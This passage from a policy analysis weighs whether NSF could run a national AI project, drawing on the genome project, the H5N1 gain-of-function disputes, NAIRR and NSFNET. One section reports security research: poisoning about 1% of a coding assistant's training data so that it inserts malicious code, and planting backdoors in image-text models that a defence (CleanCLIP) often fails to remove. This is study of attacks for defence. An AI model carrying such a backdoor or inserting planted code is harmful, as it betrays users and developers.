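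Every Friday at 11 a.m. Collins held a conference call with the G-5 directors, while his staff tracked milestones and interim deadlines. He called himself the "operating manager and field marshal" of the group. Guyer and colleagues play down this role, noting that he had formal authority only over his own institute and was otherwise one of an informal group of leaders. The laboratories changed too. Waterston's laboratory employed 200 people in shifts and ran 19 hours a day, and technicians took over much of the work from doctoral students, who found it tedious.

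In 1999 the Energy Department considered letting Celera help with the three chromosomes assigned to the department. NIH could object to the deal but not forbid it. The Wellcome Trust took the matter to the British science minister, who spoke to President Clinton's science adviser, and Prime Minister Tony Blair became involved. The department dropped the idea. Talks to combine the public and private data also failed, because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights for up to five years and Collins would accept no more than one. Ari Patrinos, an Energy Department official, then arranged a truce.

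Clinton and Blair announced the two drafts together on 26 June 2000, and each side published its results in February 2001. The public laboratories had finished only about a fifth of the sequence at the time of the announcement. They completed the rest by 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule. The final version had 2.85 billion letters and 341 gaps. It covered about 99 per cent of the part of the genome that contains most genes, with roughly one error in 100,000 letters, and cost less than nine cents per finished letter.

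Competition clearly hastened the work, but it was not the only cause. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Waterston, speaking at a conference in 2000, attributed the acceleration to better sequencing machines as well as Celera's announcement. Both sides bought those machines from the company that had helped found Celera. Collins had also been discussing a tighter organisation with his centre directors since December 1997. The race was not a clean comparison of public and private research, because Celera could use everything the public project released while keeping its own data back.

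### The programme on ethical, legal and social issues

When NIH introduced Watson as head of its genome effort in 1988, he unexpectedly announced that the project would pay for research on its own ethical and social effects. The ethics programme began in 1990 with 3 per cent of the project's budget, rising to 5 per cent a year or two later. Congress made 5 per cent the minimum for NIH, which would have come to about $11 million in 1998. According to *Adapt or perish?*, this made NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics.

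A joint working group of lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and others guided the NIH and Energy Department programmes. It set up task forces on privacy and insurance and steered grants towards questions such as how employers might use genetic information. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* reports that NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences by September 1991. The programme's official goals were to understand the project's implications and develop policy options, which gave it no power over the sequencing.

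*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises the philosopher Philip Kitcher's criticism that the programme paid too much attention to later social effects and did too little to steer the research itself. Kitcher also thought it could not be truly independent while it was part of the project it studied. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", which gives its critics some support.

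Defenders reply that the programme influenced policy and social norms instead. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* credits research in this field with a number of policy changes, and *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* says that it helped establish norms on genetic manipulation and reinforced the rejection of human cloning. This is a fair defence of the programme as a source of advice to society, but it largely concedes Kitcher's point about the research. One episode supports him, because several years of funding for ethics research had not prevented a basic ethical mistake at the centre of the project. Late in the pilot phase, NIH staff realised that the people whose DNA the laboratories were sequencing had not given proper consent. The staff obtained interim approval to keep using a few of the samples while they recruited new donors.

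### How far the precedent carries

The project made good use of outside scrutiny. In 1998 about 200 people met to discuss its next five-year plan, found serious fault with the staff's draft and produced a much better one in three days. People from outside each laboratory checked its results as well as its proposals. In 1997 NIH had the centres exchange raw data files so that two other laboratories could try to reassemble each stretch of sequence. In a second round, laboratories also resequenced disputed parts. They found 120 single-letter discrepancies in 1.59 million letters, or about one in 13,000, which was within the standard. These checks partly answer the complaint that science agencies review plans but never examine the finished product. Expert judgement had its limits, though, since NIH turned down the shotgun proposal shortly before the method succeeded.

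The project is a poor guide to security, because its leaders regarded the sequence as safe to publish. They mainly feared that a company would own it, and publication was the best defence. But publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model would give them to the people security is meant to keep out.

The project's record on speed is mixed. NIH was cautious until a competitor appeared, and although it first published its call for large-scale proposals in January 1998, it made no awards until 1999. Once funded, the centres produced a draft genome in little more than a year. An AI effort under a science agency might move just as fast after a similar reorganisation, but it could not count on a rival to prompt one or on having time to catch up.

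The strongest evidence in the agency's favour is that NIH ran an industrial operation through laboratories it did not own, using the same kind of award that NSF uses for its observatories. But the genome was unusually easy to divide. Five centres could work on different chromosomes and combine the results. Five universities would find it harder to train a fifth of a frontier model each. The Energy Department's near-deal with Celera also shows that an effort can be fragile when its lead agency cannot command its partners. OSTP or NSF would face the same problem if other agencies controlled the computers.

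Some of NIH's methods would still work if the product were dangerous. A science agency could make short awards, keep its staff in weekly contact with the centres and move money towards those that perform best. It could also have one laboratory repeat another's tests under structured access. The centres could share results with each other every day inside a secure system. But they would lose the help of outsiders, and the agency would need inspectors to check whether each centre had delivered what it claimed, as NIH could do through the public databases.

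NIH could tie genome funding to output because anyone could count the letters in a database and estimate how many were wrong. Nobody can measure progress towards "advanced" or "safe" AI in this way, and a centre paid according to its test scores would have good reason to improve the scores without improving the system. The genome project's management would better suit narrower tasks, such as building a set of evaluations or reproducing a published safety result. For a powerful model, the agency would also need someone with the authority to delay the work, an authority the genome project's ethics programme never had.

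## Bird flu research and the limits of review before publication

In 2011 two laboratories altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 sometimes infects humans, often fatally, but does not spread easily among them. The experiments were relevant to whether the virus could evolve in nature to cause a pandemic. NIH helped fund both projects. The leaders of the genome project had treated their data as safe to publish, but the bird flu results might help someone start a pandemic.

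### The advisory board's reversal

NIH funded the bird flu research after ordinary peer review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, describes how NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), reviews research proposals. The process is much like NSF's merit review. NIH now tells its reviewers to flag biological hazards, and its staff go through a safety checklist. But until March 2012 the government had no general policy for screening "dual-use" research, legitimate work that others could use to do harm.

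Specialists in the misuse of research therefore saw the work only when it was finished. They sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises NIH and other agencies. According to *H5N1*, an online timeline on Tiki-Toki, *Scientific American* reported on Fouchier's work on 19 September 2011 and *New Scientist* did so on 26 September. Fouchier informed NIH and the Dutch government at the end of that month, and on 1 October NIH asked the board to review both teams' papers, which were intended for *Science* and *Nature*.

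In December the board advised the authors and journals to leave out key details. It feared that someone could use them to make and release a dangerous virus, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports a second fear, that publication would draw more laboratories into the field and make an accidental release more likely. The board could only advise. Under NSDD-189 the government's main tool for restricting the papers was classification, and NIH had paid for the work as unclassified research.

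In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and the public discussed them. The pause lasted a year.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers with additional data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision. The HHS secretary accepted this advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

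The board had reversed itself in under four months. The revisions explain part of the change, but six members still objected to Fouchier's paper after seeing them. Even well-informed reviewers could not agree on how dangerous it would be to publish the details.

### Why a check on publication comes too late

The board's advice could change what readers learned from the papers, but not the chance of an accident, because the altered viruses already existed in Rotterdam and Madison. Redaction would also have kept less secret than it appeared to, because journal editors, reviewers and colleagues knew about the work, and every other flu laboratory knew from press reports that the experiment could succeed. NIH could not recover the money, and two teams had spent years on results they might not be allowed to share.

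Voluntary review before publication was better suited to cryptography papers, since the NSA mainly worried about what foreign governments would learn from reading them. A powerful AI model is more like the virus. Its weights exist before anyone writes the paper, so stopping publication doesn't prevent theft or misuse by the laboratory's own staff. Review before publication is still worthwhile for open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. But reviewers who want to prevent a dangerous model from existing have to act before the training run.

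On 29 March 2012, the day the board met, the government issued a policy that moved its own review to an earlier stage. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), agencies would review the research itself if it made certain agents more lethal or easier to transmit. They could then require a plan to reduce the risks and, if milder measures were not enough, classify the research or stop funding it.

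### Rules from 2013 to 2025

New funding rules for work on H5N1 and 14 other dangerous agents followed in February 2013. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, call the rules "a direct response" to the controversy. The government also proposed that universities look for dual-use risks in their own laboratories. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reports that the government received 38 comments on this proposal and issued the final version in September 2014, to take effect the following year.

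That autumn the government paused funding for a narrower class of experiments, those likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. This is the best-known kind of "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. The pause, meant to give officials time to weigh the risks and benefits, lasted three years. In 2017 OSTP recommended that departments review the riskiest proposals before funding them. HHS adopted its own framework that December, six years after the argument began, and funding could resume.

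Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, writes that the new HHS panel considered only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. He adds that the panel never saw NIH-funded work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH's leaders have disputed that this work met the definition, but NIH's own staff decided whether it did.

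OSTP tried to settle such questions in May 2024 with a single policy for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects.

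OSTP gave universities a year to prepare for the policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

### What OSTP delivered

The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. OSTP had also missed an August deadline for rules on companies that make synthetic DNA to order. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. In the discussions he saw, people argued about how much the public should learn and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. Britschgi suggests that the policy may also have been delayed because OSTP was writing the administration's AI policy at the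 same time. OSTP did not answer his questions.

OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, after 441 days, and the administration published it eight days later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers work likely to make a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, if the results could seriously damage society. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes such research, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the ban applies to experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

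A proposal that might fall under the ban goes to a new review body, in addition to the usual assessment of scientific merit. The body should advise the funding agency within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. Scientists must keep checking their work after they receive the money. If it may have come under the ban, they must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Journals need only consider giving risky papers extra review. Nearly all of OSTP's requirements therefore apply before publication, which corrects the main fault of 2011.

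The policy has large gaps. It covers only institutions that take federal money, and OSTP says that stopping such research nationwide would require a new law. It also excludes purely computational work, including using software to design new organisms, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. OSTP will convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology.

The policy's vague wording may cause more trouble. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the broad categories to hamper infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, said the policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's effect therefore depends largely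 on the guidance that the funding agencies write.

The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to create the review body. The policy sets two different deadlines for their guidance, 17 November in one section and 16 January 2027 in another. In July NIH announced that it was still working with other agencies to put the policy fully into effect. A summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, describes the policy but mentions no guidance from the agencies, which is weak evidence that none had appeared. The funding suspension of May 2025 remains in force until the guidance and the review body are both in place, so this stopgap may still have governed laboratories in late 2026, although OSTP had delivered a text by then.

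The rules for screening DNA orders followed a similar pattern. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that a White House science council's new screening standard would apply from 13 October, but that the guidance that companies needed to follow it had not appeared.

This is a poor record for an office that writes binding safety policy. OSTP funds almost nothing, so its rules take effect only when other agencies write them into their awards. NIH, which controls the money, stopped considering new awards for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the 2025 order. OSTP is only partly at fault, since the President cancelled its 2024 policy the day before it was to start. But a national AI effort that relied on OSTP for its safety rules would run the same risks, and AI models change much faster than viruses. Rules tied to federal grants would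 also not cover any AI company that took no federal money.

### The funder as judge

Many critics think the deeper problem is that NIH, the main public funder of American virology, also applies the rules. Its programme officers choose projects, work with the scientists for years and want the field to succeed. An official who reports a project as dangerous may be admitting that the agency should not have paid for it. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

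Events in July 2025 seem to support the critics. NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under the President's order, but almost none involved viruses, and many concerned bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime opponent of gain-of-function work, told Britschgi that the officers in charge of virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. Ebright had no direct evidence of their motives. Confusion could explain some of the omissions, as experts had complained in May that the order's wording was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

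Defenders of the present system can reply that the funders' programme officers understand the science and see a proposal before the work begins, when a refusal does the most good. They can also demand changes and cut off funding if a laboratory ignores them. An independent board would need to hire people with the same knowledge, probably from the same field, and would still rely on the agencies to tell it what they fund. It might also be too cautious, since the public would blame it for an accident but give it little credit for a vaccine. GAO gave the funders some support when it judged HHS's procedures for assessing risk to be broadly in line with national biosafety guidance.

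GAO nevertheless found that HHS does not always publish key information about its risk reviews, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the procedures work. It has also asked for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from all laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including private ones. In March 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to create an independent board that would have to approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research.

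OSTP chose a compromise. The funding agencies set up the "independent third-party review body", its members include government officials, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision. But the body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work carried no such risk. These audits matter because under the earlier rules a project could escape review if nobody referred it.

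The same conflict would arise if NSF or another science agency led a national AI effort. The conflict would be strongest if the agency had staked its reputation on building one large model, because a finding that the model was unsafe would count against the agency's project. The agency funding the work could keep its power to stop it, but someone else should be able to decide which projects need closer review.

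### What the public argument changed

A secret review in 2011 might have kept the details of two papers out of print. It would probably not have led the government to rewrite its funding rules, because few people outside the agencies would have known the rules were inadequate. The public dispute also spread beyond the United States. The Royal Society in London and the World Health Organization held meetings on the research, and scientists outside American officials' authority joined the voluntary pause.

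Open debate also showed that some of the claims for the research were weak. Supporters had said that it would help the world prepare for a pandemic. More than a decade later, seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that such work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. An agency reviewing its own programme in private would have had less reason to ask its critics that question.

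Publicity was a risk because it told any would-be attacker that the experiment was possible. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no outbreak that had definitively come from gain-of-function research of concern, although some authors and one of GAO's experts suspect that COVID-19 did. The lack of a proven case does not show that publication was safe.

Official procedure also contributed little to the debate. According to the timeline's dates, readers of two magazines could learn of Fouchier's result before he informed NIH. A national AI laboratory could not count on a scientist to make a result public this way if its staff had signed secrecy agreements. Its managers would have to decide in advance which test results and accidents they must disclose, and to whom.

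## The National AI Research Resource

NAIRR is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI programme under a science agency. Besides NSF, 13 federal agencies and 28 companies, foundations and non-profit groups contribute to it. NAIRR lends out resources instead of building AI systems, so its history is good evidence of how a science agency shares resources but weaker evidence of whether one could run a single large project. NSFNET, the computer network that NSF created for universities in the 1980s, is a better guide to whether an agency could run such a project.

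### From task force to operations center

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up a task force with OSTP to study whether a shared AI facility was feasible. NSF and OSTP each supplied a co-chair, and the 12 members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. The task force met in public 11 times, and in January 2023 it proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Most of it, $2.25 billion, would have paid for computers, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million. The organisation running NAIRR would have received another $55–65 million a year.

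Congress did not provide the money. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NSF to start a pilot within 90 days. It opened the following January, largely with machines that agencies already supported and services that companies donated. The pilot kept running after President Trump revoked Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. It was due to expire in January 2026, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* notes. But Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended establishing NAIRR for the long term, and on 2 September NSF invited proposals for a NAIRR Operations Center.

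On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a cooperative agreement worth $35 million over five years. The Operations Center will build a new website for applicants, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, train users and gradually take over the pilot's daily work. Its deputy director said it would support the Genesis Mission by giving more researchers access to computing and data.

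The Operations Center has a modest role. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) provides it no money to do research, to buy or operate the main computers, or to run competitions for new ones. An NSF programme office oversees the center, and NSF will review its performance after two years. Its $7 million a year is roughly an eighth of what the task force thought an operating organisation would need, though the task force was planning for a much larger NAIRR.

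Two of the task force's 12 members came from universities that NSF later chose. Dan Stanzione runs the Texas centre, and Michael Norman was a professor at UC San Diego. NSF held an open competition, but few American universities have run computing for the whole country. The people best qualified to review such a project are often those who planned it or hope to operate it, which limits how independent outside review of very large projects can be.

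### Funding and the CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in 2023, would write NAIRR into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in the House in 2025, and two senators from each party did the same in the Senate in spring 2026. According to Congress Docket, a legislation-tracking site, the Senate bill would give NSF one year to establish NAIRR and put an NSF office in charge of its budget and policies. FedScoop reports that NAIRR would also offer structured access to AI models, and places to test AI systems in a joint project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

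Congress had not passed the bill when the senators reintroduced it. It has supporters in both parties and in the technology industry, so a crowded calendar may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that Obernolte had helped write a larger AI package, but none of its bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. If the CREATE AI Act passes, Congress will still have to provide the money each year.

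Funding for NAIRR has been small so far. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a fiscal year 2026 spending package with $8.75 billion for NSF, including $30 million for the NAIRR pilot. The task force's plan averaged over $430 million a year. A reported increase of $400 million for NAIRR does not match this package. The roundup lists increases of about that size for two other agencies, $415 million for NIH and about $392 million for NIST.

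NSF also pays for research computing outside that $30 million. According to NSF (2026), the office that houses NAIRR made awards worth $249 million in fiscal year 2025, including $103 million for cooperative agreements. A separate construction account funds the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which costs about $457 million and will have the largest supercomputer at any American university. In August 2026, NSF announced another $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs.

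None of this funding is secure from year to year. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that the President requested about $4 billion for all of NSF for fiscal year 2027, less than half the previous level, and that a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion. NSF made continued funding of the Operations Center conditional on available money. A university laboratory can survive a year of reduced funding by hiring fewer students, but a national AI project that had to stop training a model halfway would waste much of what it had already spent.

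### How researchers get computing time

Applicants must be based in the United States. NAIRR gives them computing time but doesn't pay salaries, so most already have a grant from another source. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) counted 11 federal agencies among their funders, including the Defense Department.

For a full-sized project, the applicant writes a three-page proposal and either picks a computer from the catalogue or asks NAIRR to choose one. The criteria in NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* include whether the project is ready to start and needs advanced computing, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team has enough experience. If the chosen machine is too busy, staff move the project to another. Awards in the pilot's first months were for six-month projects, and later awards lasted a year.

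The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave a typical decision time of within a month, though another 2024 version allowed until the end of the month after the application deadline. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes a newer option for small start-up projects, which need only a short description and receive an answer within two weeks. Actual waits may be longer than these targets, but the targets are far shorter than the roughly ten months an ordinary NSF grant takes. A science agency can evidently move quickly when it is lending time on existing machines and the stakes of each decision are low.

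Demand has exceeded supply. By April 2025 researchers had made over 600 requests, and NAIRR had about 350 approved projects under way. Antypas listed faster access among the first year's lessons. The programme has since grown. In September 2026 NSF put the total at over 800 research projects, while Bruch gives about 900 research teams and educators. Thousands of students have also used NAIRR in their courses.

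Government and industry both supply the computing. In early 2025, 266 projects used resources from federal agencies, 172 used resources from companies, and some used both. The chipmaker NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million in computing time, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic offered its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

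The pledges from NVIDIA and Microsoft alone come to more than Congress set aside for the pilot in 2026. They gave NAIRR a much quicker start than federal purchasing would have, but they make it dependent on the companies whose products its researchers may want to examine. A company can choose the topics it supports, as Anthropic did, and it can decline to renew its gift. Donated access also usually lets researchers send questions to a model but not see its weights or training records.

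NAIRR's total computing power is hard to measure because some suppliers count in chips, others in hours or dollars, but one addition gives a sense of scale. NSF paid for 272 NVIDIA chips to expand two systems at the University of Illinois, Delta and DeltaAI. According to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*, the two systems now provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million hours a year on an A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, or about 300 A100s running day and night. Meta reported using about 31 million hours on a newer, faster chip to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024. The Illinois systems would need at least 12 years to do the same work, even if all their NAIRR time went to it.

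Researchers can build useful scientific models with far less computing than general chatbots need. According to NVIDIA, one team developed a family of chemistry models on a 40-chip cluster it received through NAIRR, plus 200,000 chip-hours on an Energy Department supercomputer. The models predict properties of molecules and do not compete with general chatbots.

### Research on safety and security

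The first call for projects, which closed on 1 March 2024, prioritized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". By May, the list of priorities also covered cancer, farming, manufacturing and climate, alongside safety and security, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024). NAIRR's official goals still include progress on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

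One of the security projects, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, examined AI assistants that write computer code. The researchers built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could tamper with an assistant's training examples so that it would later insert malicious code into otherwise normal programs. In a 2024 paper, Hossen and colleagues reported that altering about 1 per cent of the examples was enough to make the assistants produce the planted code in roughly three-quarters or more of attempts. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* presents this as a new kind of risk because the attacker targets the assistant rather than the finished software.

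Jeff Bilmes's group at the University of Washington studied a related danger in models that match pictures with text. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by adding doctored images to its training data. The model then behaves normally except that it misidentifies any picture containing a particular mark, such as a small coloured patch. A method called CleanCLIP is meant to remove these backdoors by training the model further on clean data. The group trained models in several ways on 3 million and 6 million picture-text pairs and found that CleanCLIP often failed on those trained with stronger methods, and these were also the better models. A defence that had looked reliable therefore depended on how the developer had trained the model, which its users might not know.

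Both teams openly published useful results. Their work shows what outside scrutiny can achieve at modest cost, since neither project needed a frontier model. But they studied models that academics could train or download, not the largest commercial systems.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service at Northeastern University, partly closes that gap. It hosts large models on shared computers, including DeltaAI, and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter the calculations inside them. A scientist can test, for example, whether switching off one part of a model changes its answer. The service needs a model's weights, so it works with open models, including those built with NSF money, but not with closed commercial systems.

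### Speed and scale beside industry

Critics of having a science agency lead the national AI effort often compare NSF with the companies that build frontier models. On speed, they can easily point to the Operations Center, which took NSF twelve months to get from solicitation to award. Applicants had five months to write proposals, and NSF took the next seven to choose a winner and complete the agreement. Those seven months are about what NSF's normal targets allow, so the delays in its work since 2025 did not slow this award unusually.

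AI systems changed a great deal in the meantime. A common measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase over twelve months. METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, gave GPT-5 a value of about three and a half hours in January 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a few weeks before NSF published its solicitation. At the estimated rate, the figure would reach about 28 hours by the time of the award.

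That last number is an extrapolation. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the number depends heavily on the doubling time. With the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated for 2019 to 2025, tasks would have become only about three times as long during the year. The Operations Center has until September 2028 to take over the pilot's work in full, and nobody can say with much confidence how many more doublings will happen by then.

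The spending gap is even larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, about a thousand times the roughly $700 million NSF spends on AI each year.

The two amounts pay for different things, however. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment, including data centres that serve ordinary customers, but not most salaries. NSF's money supports researchers as well as computing, according to AAU's *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), a summary from an association of research universities. The Louisiana team found a weakness in coding assistants without a billion-dollar data centre.

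The two comparisons show that an NSF-led effort could not match the companies by doing more of what NSF does now. It would need either a different purpose, such as testing other people's models, or a different kind of organisation. The comparisons don't show how a science agency would perform if Congress gave it a national AI effort to run. Any agency would need a much larger budget for that, and the Defense Department doesn't have $725 billion to spend on data centres either. The slow award to a coordinating office also doesn't show that the research was slow, because the pilot kept granting computing time throughout the year.

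### NSFNET

NSF has run an operation of national importance before. In 1985 it began funding five university supercomputer centres, including the one in San Diego, and the next year it connected them with a network called NSFNET. The first version carried 56 kilobits a second, about as much as a home modem of the late 1990s, and researchers soon overloaded it.

In June 1987 NSF solicited proposals for a faster network. That November it chose Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, in partnership with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The award was a cooperative agreement, like the one for NAIRR's Operations Center. IBM supplied the equipment that directed the traffic, MCI supplied the lines, and Merit managed the network. Both companies contributed heavily from their own funds, and the state of Michigan added money.

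The new network opened in July 1988 and ran at 1.5 megabits a second, about 27 times as fast as the old one. NSF took about thirteen months to get from a solicitation to a working national network. In 2026, NSF took almost as long to get from a solicitation to a signed agreement.

Traffic on NSFNET increased more than a hundredfold between 1988 and 1992, and Merit and its partners kept up by moving the network to lines of 45 megabits a second. The number of computers on the whole internet rose from about 2,000 in 1985 to more than 2 million in 1993. NSFNET contributed to this growth as the main route between American universities for most of that time, though it was not the only cause.

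As the network succeeded, people disagreed about who should benefit from it. NSF's rules limited it to research and education. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI created a non-profit company, Advanced Network and Services, to operate the network, and the company soon began selling connections to businesses too. Competitors complained that it was profiting from a public asset, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in 1992. NSF then planned to hand over to several commercial networks, which could pass traffic to one another at public exchange points. It switched off its own network on 30 April 1995.

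NSFNET is strong evidence that a science agency can oversee large operations. NSF did so without owning the network or employing the engineers, and it ended its role at the right time. But the job was easier than building a frontier model in several ways. The Defense Department had already developed the internet's basic methods, so NSF was expanding something that worked. As with the genome, progress was easy to measure, here by how much traffic the network carried and how often it failed. IBM and MCI wanted experience in a new market, whereas today's AI companies already dominate theirs and might see a government laboratory as a rival. NSFNET also cost far less than a frontier data centre does today.

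### The security of university computing

NSFNET's weakest point was security. On 2 November 1988, four months after the faster network opened, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet. The Morris worm exploited flaws in common email and user-lookup software, guessed weak passwords, and used arrangements that let people move between trusted machines without logging in again. It kept infecting the same computers until many were too slow to use, though it did not destroy files. The usual estimate, little more than a guess, is that it reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

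Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day. Some administrators received the fixes late because they had disconnected their machines from the network to protect them. Congress's auditors concluded in 1989 that no organisation was responsible for security across the internet. The Defense Department's research agency, not NSF, paid for a new emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

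The universities' openness helped them repair the damage, but it had also helped the worm spread. That tradeoff is reasonable for most academic computing, where a machine can be running again in a few days, but not for the weights of a dangerous model, which can't be recovered once stolen.

The same habits caused trouble again in May 2020, when intruders broke into academic supercomputers in several European countries. The University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer, offline and made all users replace their passwords and access keys. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also closed their systems to outside users. The intruders had stolen researchers' logins and used them to move from one centre to the next. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, found that one group was using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. This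 was fairly harmless, but someone who can run programs from a researcher's account can usually also copy that researcher's files, which in an AI project might include model weights.

NSF's research-security programme mostly addresses the risks of researchers' foreign ties. In 2024 NSF committed $67 million over five years to the SECURE Center, which the University of Washington leads and which helps universities assess the risks of foreign partnerships. The same year it introduced TRUST, a procedure in which NSF staff check selected proposals, starting with quantum research, for undisclosed foreign posts or funding and for possible national security uses. These checks may keep an unsuitable person out of a project, but they don't stop a thief with a stolen password. NSF also funds Trusted CI, a group that advises its facilities on cybersecurity, but the advice is not binding.

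NIH and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, a part of NAIRR whose main purpose is to let researchers use controlled data, such as medical records, without exposing anyone's private information. Antypas reported demand for it from researchers with sensitive data, and several of its contributors are health-data companies. Its methods overlap with those for guarding model weights, since both require restricted accounts and records of who opened which file. But hospital databases and frontier models attract different thieves, and NAIRR Secure's designers did not set out to stop a foreign intelligence service intent on stealing a particular file.

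The Operations Center will set security requirements for NAIRR's users and suppliers while following NSF's principles of "openness, reciprocity, and transparency". It can refuse to connect a supplier that does not meet them, but it does not run the suppliers' machines. These controls may be enough for a service with hundreds of research teams and thousands of students, most of whom have nothing that would be dangerous if stolen. An NSF-led effort that trained a dangerous model would need a separate facility with few users and tightly controlled accounts, so it would give up much of the wide access that makes NAIRR valuable.

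## Open models funded by NSF

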